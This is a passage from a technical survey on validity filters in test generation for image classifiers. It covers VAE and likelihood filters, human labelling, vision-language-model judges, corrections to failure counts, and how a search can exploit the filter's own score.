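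The team tried 720 configurations on each of two datasets. One contained 6,493 power-grid photographs with artificial fog, rain or snow, and the other contained 1,574 CIFAR-10 images with changes such as frost or lower contrast. The table shows the least human labelling that reached each accuracy. The experiments used existing labels wherever the method required a human one, so those pairs count as correct. The last column is calculated with those pairs excluded.

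| Dataset | Pairs labelled by people | Accuracy over all pairs | Accuracy on pairs the classifier labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 19.5% | 96% | 95% |
| Power grid | 43% | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 94% |

The power-grid results are impressive, because accepting every input would score only 54%. On CIFAR-10, where accepting every input scores 81%, the gain is smaller and requires far more labels. Humans already label 82% of the inputs there, so labelling the rest would take little extra work. The team picked these results as the best of many runs, so a tester who has to choose a configuration in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

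When Ghobari and colleagues compared HiL-TV with single-measure filters, they gave every method the same number of human labels and repeated each experiment 20 times. HiL-TV's accuracy averaged 97.0% over both datasets. Even without the loop, a classifier using all 13 measures was more accurate than a threshold on VIF by 4.6 points on average, and more accurate than a threshold on VAE error by 15.0 points. The loop added 7.5 points, so the full method was about 22 points ahead of VAE error alone. (The abstract gives the margin over VIF as 5.4, which the results section reports as the gain in precision.)

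VAE error had almost no correlation with the human validity labels, with coefficients of 0.02 for the power-grid images and −0.09 for CIFAR-10. On the power-grid images, the similarity between features from a pre-trained network had a correlation of 0.78, and VIF had 0.70. No measure did well on CIFAR-10, where the strongest correlation was −0.28.

Ghobari and colleagues blame the VAE's architecture, which they took from earlier work and did not adapt to each dataset. They doubt that most practitioners have the time or expertise for such tuning. The architecture may well be part of the problem, but the score also seems unsuited to the task. Their industrial partner adds snow because its training data lack it. Convincing and nonsensical snow are both new to the VAE, so there is little reason to expect its error to separate them. The VAE also scores the altered image without the original photograph,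 so it can't detect that a cracked insulator has become an intact one.

The CIFAR-10 labels measure a rather different property from validity in Riccio and Tonella's sense. Crowd workers saw each image for at most 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. An altered image counted as valid if the majority gave it the same answer as the original. An unrecognisable image of a cat is still "not a car", so it would probably count as valid.

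HiL-TV compares each test input with the original it was made from, so it suits weather effects and small pixel changes. It suits Sinvad and DeepJanus less well, because these tools can change a digit's shape considerably while keeping it readable. Similarity to the original would then understate validity.

### SelfOracle in later studies

Researchers have continued to use SelfOracle to judge validity automatically, largely because of the 2022 study. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) applies it to the unusual inputs that its method finds, and cites SelfOracle's "high agreement" with human assessment. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for using it in *XMutant*. Their test generator moves a digit's control points, as DeepJanus does, but uses a map of the network's attention to choose which point to move and where.

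The 2022 counts only weakly support this use. People judged all 96 of the DeepJanus digits from MNIST valid, and SelfOracle accepted all of them. This shows that SelfOracle accepts readable digits of this kind, but not whether it would reject unreadable ones.

Chen and colleagues also asked ten people to identify the digits. SelfOracle accepted about 95% of XMutant's failing digits, while people found about 90% valid. For DeepJanus, SelfOracle's acceptance rate fell steeply after about 200 rounds of random mutation, and the share of digits that people could identify also declined. The filter and the people ranked the two tools in the same order. This agreement is the best sign so far that SelfOracle can detect invalid digits at all.

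The paper compares only overall rates. If SelfOracle rejects 5% of the digits and people reject 10%, the two could disagree about anywhere from 5% to 15% of the digits, depending on how much their rejections overlap. SelfOracle's settings are also unclear. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and says this matches the original study, but that study used 0.01%. It also describes 95% as SelfOracle's validity threshold.

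Other researchers have stopped using automatic filters to check validity. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used 364 human assessors instead. It left out DAIV and SelfOracle because they check only whether inputs are in distribution, not whether they keep their labels. Riccio and Stocco both worked on the paper, and Stocco helped develop SelfOracle, so the decision came from people familiar with the filters.

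### How human verdicts vary

The benchmark also suggests that the 90% validity rate in the 2022 study was unusually high. The benchmark used the same search method to compare VAEs, generative adversarial networks (networks trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones) and diffusion models. With the larger of two search steps, both assessors accepted 74% of the failing MNIST digits from the VAE and 40% of those from the diffusion model. They accepted 23% of the diffusion model's failing images for SVHN and 100% for pizza.

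Part of the gap arises because the two studies calculate validity differently. The benchmark reports valid images as a share of all failing images, including those on which the assessors disagreed, while Riccio and Tonella excluded those images. Under the benchmark's rule, the validity of Sinvad's ImageNet images in the 2022 study would fall from 60% to 30%, because people agreed on only half of them.

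In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), assessors can answer "Unsure" when asked whether an image still belongs to its original class, and the paper reports the share of such answers as an ambiguity score. Reporting these answers seems better than dropping the images, since a filter is most likely to be wrong about images that people find difficult.

The validity rate also depends on which images people judge. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and diffusion models to rewrite parts of a photograph. In a random sample of 300 of its images, people gave 99.7% the correct label. In a separate sample of images that the network had misclassified, they judged only 82.7% valid. A test generator that searches for failures will therefore tend to select invalid images, so the validity rate across all generated images is a poor estimate of the rate among the failures.

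### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. A tester could ask it which digit an image shows, or whether it shows a digit at all, as Riccio and Tonella asked people. Such a model is trained on far more data than the network under test, so it might accept a grey digit and reject a patchwork. Its answer would also give the class, which a reconstruction error can't do.

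Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o-mini to judge whether altered film reviews were valid, because human judgement of such texts is subjective and laborious. They asked it five times to label each review as positive, negative or invalid, and it accepted more than 89% of the reviews. They did not compare its labels for these reviews with human judgements.

For images, the evidence comes from related tasks, and models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly did poorly. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about the anatomy of generated figures with 51.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while a person reached 78.2%. On composition, it scored 75.2% and the person scored 99%. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), five models rated how well generated images matched their prompts. Their ratings correlated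 with people's at 0.43 to 0.56, compared with 0.91 between two groups of people.

Reading a single digit is much easier than judging a scene. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Select Trustworthy Super-Resolution Samples Generated by Diffusion Models* (2025), the older model BLIP identified a 5 in 95.9% of its responses to sharpened versions of a blurry image. But these images were attempts to restore a real 5, whereas test generators are designed to find images that networks misread.

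The GPT-4o results understate what current models can do. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tested models on finding faults in AI-generated images, including errors of structure, texture and world knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 84% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 81%, while the best human participant scored about 73%. However, finding faults is closer to judging realism than validity. A model that flags every odd shadow might reject many images that people can label easily, so the wording of the question put to the model would matter a great deal.

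A model's labels can also change a study's conclusion even when the model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. In *DifFRACT* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached that level of agreement in four of five experiments, but one effect shrank from 7.9 percentage points with the human labels to 2.5 with the model's and was no longer statistically significant. In testing, the model used as a judge may also share weaknesses with the network under test. If both misclassify the same distorted 5 as a 6, the judge will label the image a valid 6 and the tester will dismiss a real failure.

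None of these studies used a vision-language model to filter test inputs and compared its verdicts with people's image by image. Such a comparison could start with the 914 images from the 2022 study. The model would agree with people more often than a filter that accepts every image only if it rejected more invalid images than valid ones.

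## How filtering changes reported failures and coverage

A filter removes real failures from a test report when it rejects readable digits, and leaves false failures in when it accepts unreadable ones. The number of reported failures therefore depends on the filter as well as the network under test. The size of the filter's effect depends partly on which quantity the tester reports.

### What a tester can count

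The simplest measure is the number of failing tests. It grows with running time and the number of seeds, so a tester may report failures per seed instead. A tester can also report the share of accepted tests that fail. Developers probably care most about the failure probability in use, the chance that the network errs on an input it receives in operation.

Filtering can greatly reduce the number of failures found per seed. In one experiment, Dola and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 200 seeds for each of eight networks. It took up to 30 steps from each seed, stopping early if it found a failing image that DAIV accepted. For the smallest MNIST network, DAIV checked 1,832 failing candidates and accepted one. It accepted 36 of 5,606 candidates across the four MNIST networks and 85 of 633 across the four SVHN networks. Many candidates come from the same seed and so are not independent, which makes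 failures per seed a better measure than the share of candidates accepted. After filtering, DeepXplore found 0.045 failures per seed on MNIST and 0.11 on SVHN.

An average per seed can also hide how unevenly the failures are spread. In *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026), 77.6% of seeds led to at least one failure when chosen with the paper's own method, compared with 7.0% when chosen with the method from an older tool, TensorFuzz.

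The share of accepted tests that fail is uninformative for a generator that outputs only failing tests, because it is 100% by construction, before and after filtering. It also doesn't estimate the failure probability in use, because the generator searches for failures instead of sampling inputs as they occur. For example, the four MNIST networks misclassify about 1% of ordinary test digits, but every test that DLFuzz outputs for them is a reported failure.

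Some generators also keep the tests that pass. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, counted passing and failing tests before and after adding a filter to a coverage-guided search. The filter is Outlier Exposure, a detector trained with examples of unrelated data, rather than a generative model. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores on familiar data. Berend ran one version of the search to raise neuron coverage and another to raise k-multisection coverage, which is measured by dividing the range of values each neuron took on the training data into *k* sections and counting the sections that the tests reach.

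| Dataset | Search aims to raise | Failing tests before | Failing tests after | Failing share before | Failing share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | k-multisection coverage | 3,656 | 3,299 | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| MNIST | Neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST | k-multisection coverage | 2,395 | 2,210 | 12.8% | 11.9% |

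The shares are calculated from Berend's counts. In the first row, failures fall by more than half, but the failing share hardly changes because passing tests fall at a similar rate. In the last row, the number of passing tests rises from 16,370 to 16,413, which discarding tests cannot explain. Berend's search returns accepted passing tests to the seed pool, so the counts reflect both the tests the filter discards and its effect on what the search generates next.

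Berend also retrained the networks on 10,000 failing tests. Networks retrained on accepted failures were 10.05% more accurate on a separate set of 2,000 failing tests than those retrained on unfiltered failures. This suggests that the accepted failures were more useful, although the result would be less surprising if most of those 2,000 tests were in distribution. Unfiltered failures can also help. Vekariya and colleagues count any altered input that the network misclassifies as a "corner case" and set no strict limit on its distance from the seed. Retraining on these inputs raised accuracy on new altered images by an average of 77.5 percentage points and lowered it on the original test set by 0.4 points. This shows that the network learned to handle the alterations, but it doesn't show whether the network will encounter them in use.

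### How many tests the generative models reject

In the most cited measurement of invalid tests, Dola and colleagues reported that DAIV rejected 42% of generated tests on average. They gave DeepXplore and DLFuzz 500 random seeds from each dataset, and ran DeepConcolic from a single seed for up to 12 hours. They then repeated the measurement with PixelCNN++ in place of the VAE. The two models rejected the following shares of tests for the four MNIST networks (LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 and a custom network).

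| Test generator | Rejected by the VAE | Rejected by PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, patch of noise | Over 90% for every network | A high share |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 94% for LeNet-1, 63% for LeNet-5, under 1% for the other two | A high share |
| DeepXplore, blackout | Under 1% for every network | None |
| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% for the three LeNets, under 1% for the custom network | All |
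| DeepConcolic | All | All |

The 42% average depends heavily on which tools and transformations are included, because their results differ so much. The lighting results vary widely even though all four networks use the same seeds and filter, possibly because DeepXplore brightens the image to fool some networks and darkens it to fool others. Brightening turns the black background grey, which the VAE penalises heavily, while darkening leaves it black.

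A tester of the custom network would report nearly all of DLFuzz's failures if the filter used the VAE, but none if it used PixelCNN++. Both filters had an F-measure of 0.99 in calibration, so the disagreement could not have been predicted from those scores. In Riccio and Tonella's separate sample of DLFuzz digits, whenever people agreed about an image, they judged it valid. If the digits in the two studies were similar, PixelCNN++ was wrong about nearly all of them.

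*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) explains such rejections by arguing that the distributions generative models learn contain only information about features, so they easily filter out changes to individual pixels. PixelCNN++ is probably especially sensitive to such changes on MNIST, because it predicts black background pixels with near certainty, so even a faint change to one sharply lowers the image's likelihood.

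PixelCNN++ rejected more of DLFuzz's SVHN tests than the VAE did (over 60% compared with 9% to 20%), but fewer of DeepXplore's tests. The two models agreed completely only on DeepConcolic, whose tests they rejected for all eight networks. That result comes from one seed per network, and Riccio and Tonella did not have people judge DeepConcolic's tests.

### Coverage that comes from rejected tests

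Rejected tests can raise a network's coverage because largely the same neurons process valid and invalid inputs. Dola and colleagues give an example for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The first 100 DeepXplore tests that the VAE accepted activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. The first 100 that it rejected activated 35. The two sets together activated 42, which raised coverage to 0.808.

So six neurons counted as covered only because of rejected tests. But the combined set is also twice as large, so another 100 accepted tests might have activated some of those six. In the matching example for DLFuzz, the accepted tests covered 24 neurons and the rejected tests added none.

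The paper extends the comparison to eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures, for 96 cases in all. The measures are neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage (with *k* = 100), neuron boundary coverage, which counts values above or below the range seen in training, and strong neuron activation coverage, which counts only values above it. Dola and colleagues report that rejected tests covered at least as much as accepted ones in 72% of cases, and more in 25% of cases. They also report that rejected tests raised overall coverage by more than 10% in 25% of cases.

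These percentages overstate the evidence. DeepConcolic generated the tests in 32 of the 96 cases, and the filter rejected all of its tests, so the accepted set is empty. In the other 64 cases, by a count of the published tables, rejected tests matched or beat accepted ones 38 times (59%), including five ties in which neither set covered anything. The result also depends on the tool. Rejected tests matched or beat accepted ones in 27 of 32 cases for DeepXplore, but in only 11 of 32 for DLFuzz. Both 25% figures match a count of 24 cases with a difference of more than ten percentage points, 15 from DeepConcolic and 9 from DeepXplore.

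For the MNIST networks, removing the rejected tests changes coverage as follows.

| Network | Generator | Neuron coverage, all tests | Neuron coverage, accepted tests | k-multisection, all tests | k-multisection, accepted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | DeepXplore | 55.8% | 38.5% | 58.8% | 11.3% |
| LeNet-1 | DLFuzz | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.4% | 49.2% |
| LeNet-4 | DeepXplore | 75.0% | 65.5% | 62.4% | 7.1% |
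| LeNet-4 | DLFuzz | 71.6% | 71.6% | 54.2% | 49.7% |
| LeNet-5 | DeepXplore | 79.1% | 70.9% | 59.9% | 12.5% |
| LeNet-5 | DLFuzz | 78.0% | 78.0% | 52.2% | 45.8% |
| Custom | DeepXplore | 73.3% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Custom | DLFuzz | 71.7% | 71.7% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

(The LeNet-1 values are lower than the 0.808 in the example, so the example presumably used different settings.)

With DeepXplore, k-multisection coverage drops sharply after filtering. Part of the drop may be due to the smaller number of tests, since adding tests can never lower coverage. For example, DAIV rejected under 1% of DLFuzz's tests for the custom network, and the rejected tests reached 1.6% of the sections, compared with 47.5% for the accepted ones. To separate the effect of validity from that of the number of tests, a tester would have to compare accepted and rejected sets of equal size.

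Lower coverage doesn't necessarily make a test suite worse. Coverage-guided testing is based on the assumption that broader coverage makes tests more likely to reveal errors, but Guo and colleagues list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Riccio and Tonella cite earlier results in which higher neuron coverage didn't necessarily come with more failures and could make inputs less natural. Counting rejected tests inflates coverage, which matters most when testers use coverage to decide when to stop. For example, a tester using DeepXplore on LeNet-4 with a target of 70% neuron coverage would reach it if all tests counted, but not if only accepted tests did.

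*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) proposes a measure called IDC that filters the tests before it computes coverage. It encodes each accepted test with a VAE and divides the range of each informative latent variable into intervals. Coverage is the share of feasible interval combinations that the accepted tests reach, for instance across every set of three variables. A rejected test can't raise coverage, even if it is a readable digit that the filter rejected by mistake.

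### Correcting the count

If a tester knows the filter's error rates, they can estimate how many of the original failures were valid. Suppose that a generator outputs $N$ failing tests, of which a share $v$ is valid. The filter accepts valid tests at a rate $a$ and invalid tests at a rate $b$. (In the earlier threshold calculations, $a$ stood for the share of valid tests wrongly rejected, which is one minus the $a$ used here.) The number of failures left after filtering is

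$$R = N\big(va + (1-v)b\big),$$

and solving for $v$ gives

$$v = \frac{R/N - b}{a - b}.$$

For example, if $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.3$ and the filter accepts 600 of 1,000 failures, then $v = 0.5$. Of the 600 reported failures, 450 are valid and 150 are invalid. The filter has also discarded 50 valid failures.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Researchers now use it when a language model grades other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from a calibration set with known labels.

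The correction fails if $a$ equals $b$, because $v$ then drops out of the first equation and $R$ is $Na$ whatever the share of valid tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires a nonzero denominator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. On DeepXplore's SVHN images, DAIV accepted 40.4% of the valid images and 37.5% of the invalid ones. With rates this close, an error of one percentage point in the accepted share changes the estimate of $v$ by about 35 percentage points.

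*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also assumes that the judge does better than guessing, which here means $a > b$. DAIV violates this assumption on DeepXplore's MNIST images, where it accepted 10 of 75 valid images and all 18 invalid ones. In that batch, a higher acceptance rate would indicate more invalid images.

The rates must also apply to the tests in question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction and notes that the correction assumes constant error rates across the whole set. Test filters don't satisfy this assumption. Across the five tools in the human study, DAIV accepted 73.6% of the valid SVHN images and 42.9% of the invalid ones. Applying those rates to Sinvad's images, all of which DAIV accepted, would give an estimated valid share of 186%. For DeepJanus's images, all of which DAIV rejected, the estimate would be −139%.

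A tester therefore needs human labels for images from the same generator, and a random sample of such labels already gives an estimate of $v$. The filter can still make that estimate more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines a method called PPI++, which in this setting computes

$$\hat v = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of the labelled sample that people call valid, $p_{\text{all}}$ and $p_{\text{sample}}$ are the filter's acceptance rates on the remaining tests and on the sample, and the method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance. Suppose that people call 80% of a sample valid, and that the filter accepts 70% of the sample but 74% of the rest. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 82%. If the filter's verdicts are unrelated to validity, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the tester simply uses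 the human sample. This version has no denominator that can vanish, so it seems the safer choice for the filters studied so far.

### One filter that hides failures and one that hides nothing

Two batches from Riccio and Tonella's study show how far a filtered count can be from the truth in each direction.

All 99 DLFuzz digits on which people agreed were valid, but DAIV kept only 40 of them. So $v$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.404, and $b$ can't be estimated because the batch contains no invalid images. Correcting the count with DAIV's calibration rates, $a = 0.997$ and $b = 0.014$, gives about 39 valid failures, which is slightly further from 99 than the uncorrected 40.

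People agreed on whether 74 of Sinvad's failing SVHN images were valid, calling 67 valid and 7 invalid. SelfOracle accepted all 74, so its acceptance rate is 1 for both groups, the correction becomes 0/0, and the filter provides no information. Removing the 7 invalid images would not have helped much. The seeds all showed a 5, but people still saw a 5 in only 9% of the valid images. That leaves about 6 valid failures with a correct expected label, so the filtered count of 74 is about 12 times too high.

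### Failures whose label has changed

Sinvad's result on SVHN is extreme, but other tools also changed many labels. In the table below, a true failure is a valid image that people still read as a 5 but the network misclassified. Each estimate is the number of valid images multiplied by the published share of preserved labels.

| Dataset | Test generator | Images people agreed on | Valid | Labels preserved | True failures, estimated | Kept by DAIV | Kept by SelfOracle |
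|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 | 75 | 92% | 69 | 28 | 33 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99 | 99 | 99% | 98 | 40 | 99 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 96 | 96 | 58% | 56 | 94 | 96 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94 | 93 | 54% | 50 | 86 | 94 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96 | 96 | 93% | 89 | 92 | 96 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 | 52 | 79% | 41 | 27 | 67 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73 | 70 | 50% | 35 | 73 | 73 |
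| SVHN | Sinvad | 74 | 67 | 9% | 6 | 74 | 74 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75 | 61 | 46% | 28 | 74 | 75 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76 | 46 | 9% | 4 | 0 | 1 |

On ImageNet, where the intended label was pizza, the four tools preserved between 83% and 100% of labels.

With the ImageNet images included, about 540 of the 914 images on which people agreed are true failures. Of the other 370 or so, 95 are invalid and about 280 are valid but have a changed label. Even a perfect validity filter would therefore have removed only a quarter of the false failures in this study.

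The estimates have two weaknesses. First, the network can still be wrong about an image whose label has changed. For example, it might classify a 5 that has become a 1 as a 7. The percentages don't separate such errors from cases where the network correctly classifies the 1, so the true-failure column is a lower bound on the network's real errors among the valid images. Second, some of the lost labels on SVHN may reflect how hard the photographs are to read. DLFuzz makes changes too small to notice, so it seems unlikely that these turned half of its 5s into other digits. People may have misread some of the seeds too.

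The losses for Sinvad and Feature Perturbations on MNIST are easier to believe, because both tools change the images a generative model produces. DeepXplore and DLFuzz kept at least 92% of their labels on the same dataset.

### Comparing test generators

Filters treat these tools so differently that filtering can reverse a comparison between them. On MNIST, DAIV kept 94 of Sinvad's failures and 28 of DeepXplore's, which makes Sinvad look more than three times as productive. But by the estimates above, DeepXplore found more true failures, 69 compared with Sinvad's 56. A validity filter based on a generative model favours tools that draw their images from one, and on MNIST those tools also change the label most often.

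A large difference between tools can remain after the correction. *DiffGAN* (2024) describes a tool that searches a generative model's latent space for images on which two classifiers disagree. It produced about four times as many disagreements as the earlier tool DRfuzz in the same time. When two classifiers disagree on a valid image, at least one must be wrong, whatever class the image shows, so this kind of testing does not depend on the seed's label.

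DRfuzz and DiffGAN each filter their output with a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, rather than with a VAE or a likelihood. DiffGAN also rejects any image whose structural similarity to its closest training image is below 40%. The team set this limit by labelling 1,000 generated images for each dataset.

Three experts then judged random samples of about 380 accepted images for each tool and pair of classifiers. On MNIST, they considered 80% to 91% of DiffGAN's images valid and 75% to 82% of DRfuzz's. On CIFAR-10, the shares were 71% to 78% for DiffGAN and 58% to 67% for DRfuzz. So the experts rejected up to 42% of the images that had passed an automatic filter.

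Multiplying each disagreement count by its valid share increases DiffGAN's lead by between 1% and 22%, depending on the pair of classifiers. The fourfold lead therefore doesn't come from invalid images. If DRfuzz had found 10% more disagreements than DiffGAN on CIFAR-10, the same correction would have put DiffGAN ahead.

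## Using the score inside the search for failures

Filtering after the search wastes most of the work when few candidates pass, as happened with DeepXplore on MNIST. A tester can use the generative model earlier, either by adding its score to the search objective or by searching only among images that its decoder can produce. Both methods find plausible failures more efficiently, but they make the results depend more on the generative model's errors.

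### Adding the score to the objective

DeepXplore changes a seed by gradient ascent. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect its objective, then moves the pixels in the direction that increases the objective fastest. Dola and colleagues call this objective obj1 and add a second term, obj2, from DAIV's VAE. Their algorithm repeats the following steps up to 30 times for each seed:

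1. As in the calculation of reconstruction probability, the program encodes the current image $x$, draws a code at random and decodes it. The probability density of $x$ under the decoder's output is obj2.
2. The program computes the gradient of $\text{obj1}+\lambda\,\text{obj2}$ with respect to the pixels.
3. It applies DeepXplore's constraints to the gradient, such as allowing only changes in lighting, and moves the image one step.
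4. It computes the new image's reconstruction probability. If the image is a failing candidate and the score reaches the threshold, the program saves it and goes on to the next seed.

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims. If it is too small, the VAE hardly affects the search. If it is too large, the search stays among easily reconstructed images, which the network usually classifies correctly. Dola and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best configuration, so their results may be slightly optimistic.

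The table adds up their published results for four networks per dataset, with 200 seeds for each network.

| Dataset | Method | Failing candidates | Accepted | Minutes per accepted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore, filtered afterwards | 5,606 | 36 | 9.7 |
| MNIST | DeepXplore with the VAE term | 1,547 | 191 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore, filtered afterwards | 633 | 85 | 3.9 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore with the VAE term | 303 | 141 | 3.0 |

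The paper reports that the new method produced 5.6 times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and that the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. (The totals above give 5.3 and 1.7 times as many tests, and a fall from 5.6 to 2.2 minutes.) Most of the gain comes from the three LeNets, where accepted tests rose from 7 to 139, compared with 29 to 52 for the custom MNIST network. On SVHN, the new method took 29% longer in total, so the time per accepted test fell only modestly.

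The VAE term raised the share of failing candidates that met the threshold from 0.6% to 12% on MNIST and from 13% to 47% on SVHN. The guided search still produced 1,356 failing MNIST candidates below the threshold. Dola and colleagues conclude that their method eliminates invalid tests. The saved tests are all valid by the VAE's standard, but only because step 4 rejects the other candidates.

### How a search can exploit the score

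In this experiment, the same VAE guides the search and determines which tests count as valid. Dola and colleagues used PixelCNN++ to check tests from the older tools, but they report no such check for the guided search, and no human judgements. The results therefore show that the search got better at producing inputs that pass the VAE's validity check, but not necessarily at producing readable digits.

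The difference matters because optimisation tends to find inputs that the scorer overrates. Suppose that each of 1,000 candidate images has a score equal to its true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error averages 0 for a randomly chosen candidate, but about 2.3 for the highest-scoring one, which is half of its average score of about 4.6.

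A gradient search can also move in directions that the score ignores. Take the linear autoencoder from the earlier example, which reconstructs $(x_1,x_2)$ as $(x_1,0)$, and suppose that the failure objective is $x_1+x_2$. Starting at the origin, a search without the autoencoder moves diagonally and eventually reaches $(10,10)$. A filter rejects this point because its vertical error is 10. Now add the logarithm of the reconstruction probability, with a decoder standard deviation of 0.1 and $\lambda=1$. The vertical coordinate stops changing when

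$$1-100x_2=0,$$

at $x_2=0.01$. The reconstruction term is constant along the horizontal axis, so $x_1$ keeps growing and the search reaches $(10,0.01)$. The filter accepts this point, although it is ten standard deviations from the centre of the training data. Guiding the search has produced a wrongly accepted test that filtering alone would have avoided.

Something similar could happen with images. In Riccio and Tonella's study, DAIV accepted DeepXplore's unreadable MNIST images more readily than its readable ones. If the unreadable images were mostly very dark, adding DAIV's score to the lighting search could lead it to darken digits further. A likelihood model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher scores to plain images, so a search could raise the score by removing contrast.

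The algorithm stops at the first failing image that passes the threshold instead of looking for the highest possible score, and it takes at most 30 steps. These limits probably make severe exploitation less likely, but only a separate judge could show how often it occurs.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, check their tool, Latte, with a model that plays no part in the search. They use DINOv2, a pre-trained image network, to measure how far Latte's generated images have drifted from their seeds. This is a better check than reusing the generator's own score. A second VAE trained on the same data would be weaker, because it may share many of the generator's errors. People should still judge a sample of the images, since the distance between features doesn't show whether a digit is readable.

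### Placing the decoder before the network

The other approach is to search only the latent space, as Kang and colleagues do with Sinvad. Toledo and colleagues generalize this idea as DFV (distribution-based falsification and verification). Falsification means searching for an input that violates a stated property of the network, and verification means trying to prove that no such input exists.

If $M$ is a decoder and $N$ is the network under test, DFV joins them into a single network, $N(M(z))$. An existing tool then searches for a code $z$ instead of an image. The property to check becomes

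$$\forall z\in[-c,c]^d:\ \phi\big(N(M(z))\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of latent variables, $c$ limits each of them, and $\phi$ is the required property of the output. When a tool finds a violating code, the decoder turns it into an image that a developer can inspect.

One of the properties for a FashionMNIST classifier is that the network should rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it classifies an image as a sneaker. Checking this requires no seed or correct label, so DFV avoids the problem of labels that change during the search. But the network can violate the property and still classify the image correctly, if the image really shows a sneaker and only the lower-ranked classes are in an odd order.

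In the main experiment, each tool ran five times on each of 20 properties, for 100 runs per tool. The decoder had only two latent variables, each limited to between −3 and 3. Adding the decoder raised the counterexamples' median reconstruction similarity from under 0.1 to above 0.6 but reduced their number. DeepFool, which looks for a small change that alters the network's output, found 74 counterexamples without the decoder and 56 with it. PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps within fixed limits, found 85 without it and 71 with it.

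The verifier nnenum proved 25 problems with the decoder in place. There are only 20 properties, so the 25 must include repeated runs and could cover as few as five properties. The decoder has just one hidden layer of 24 neurons, because the verifiers could not handle a large decoder. Each proof covers only the images that this decoder can make from a square of codes, so a real photograph of a sneaker could still violate the property.

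An experiment by Toledo and colleagues with DroNet, a network that steers a drone, casts doubt on their argument that counterexamples a tool finds only without the decoder are probably invalid. PGD found violations of all ten properties without a generative model, of six with a VAE, and of two with a generative adversarial network (GAN). It therefore found violations of at least four properties with the VAE but not with the GAN. Either the VAE's counterexamples for those properties are invalid, or the search with the GAN missed valid ones. The GAN's images were sharper than the VAE's but had fewer recognisable road features, so it is hard to say which model to trust.

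The size of the search region also changes how often the search finds counterexamples. With eight latent variables, PGD found them in 25 of 100 runs when each variable had to stay within $c = 0.25$ of zero, and in 95 runs when $c$ was 1.25. The choice of $c$ therefore affects the reported count much as the choice of a filter's threshold does. The similarity score is little help in choosing $c$, because its median fell from 0.80 at $c = 0.25$ to 0.68 at $c = 1.25$, then rose above 0.75 at $c = 4$, even though the looser limit allows much less typical codes.

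### How much of the distribution a limit covers

Toledo and colleagues write that with $c=5$, verification covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That is the probability that a single standard normal variable lies within five standard deviations of its mean. With more latent variables, the share depends on the shape of the region. The paper describes a ball, which limits the distance from the centre, but existing tools can't handle its nonlinear constraint. Toledo and colleagues therefore use a cube, which limits each variable separately.

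| Latent variables | Cube with $c=3$ | Cube with $c=5$ | Ball with radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.99994% | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.9999% | 99.9996% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 99.9995% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.994% | about $10^{-13}$% |
| 512 | 25% | 99.97% | effectively 0% |

The ball fails in 100 dimensions because a typical draw lies about $\sqrt{100}=10$ from the centre. The cube with $c=5$ still holds nearly all of the distribution, so the claim is roughly right for the region DFV searches. The cube with $c=3$ was adequate for the two latent variables in the main experiment. For a model with 512 latent variables, as in the drone experiment, it would leave out three quarters of the distribution.

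The cube also includes many codes that random sampling would almost never produce. With $c=3$ and 100 latent variables, a point chosen uniformly from the cube is typically about 17 from the centre, and each corner is 30 away. A tool that pushes many variables to their limits at once would end up near a corner, where the decoder has had little training and may not produce sensible images.

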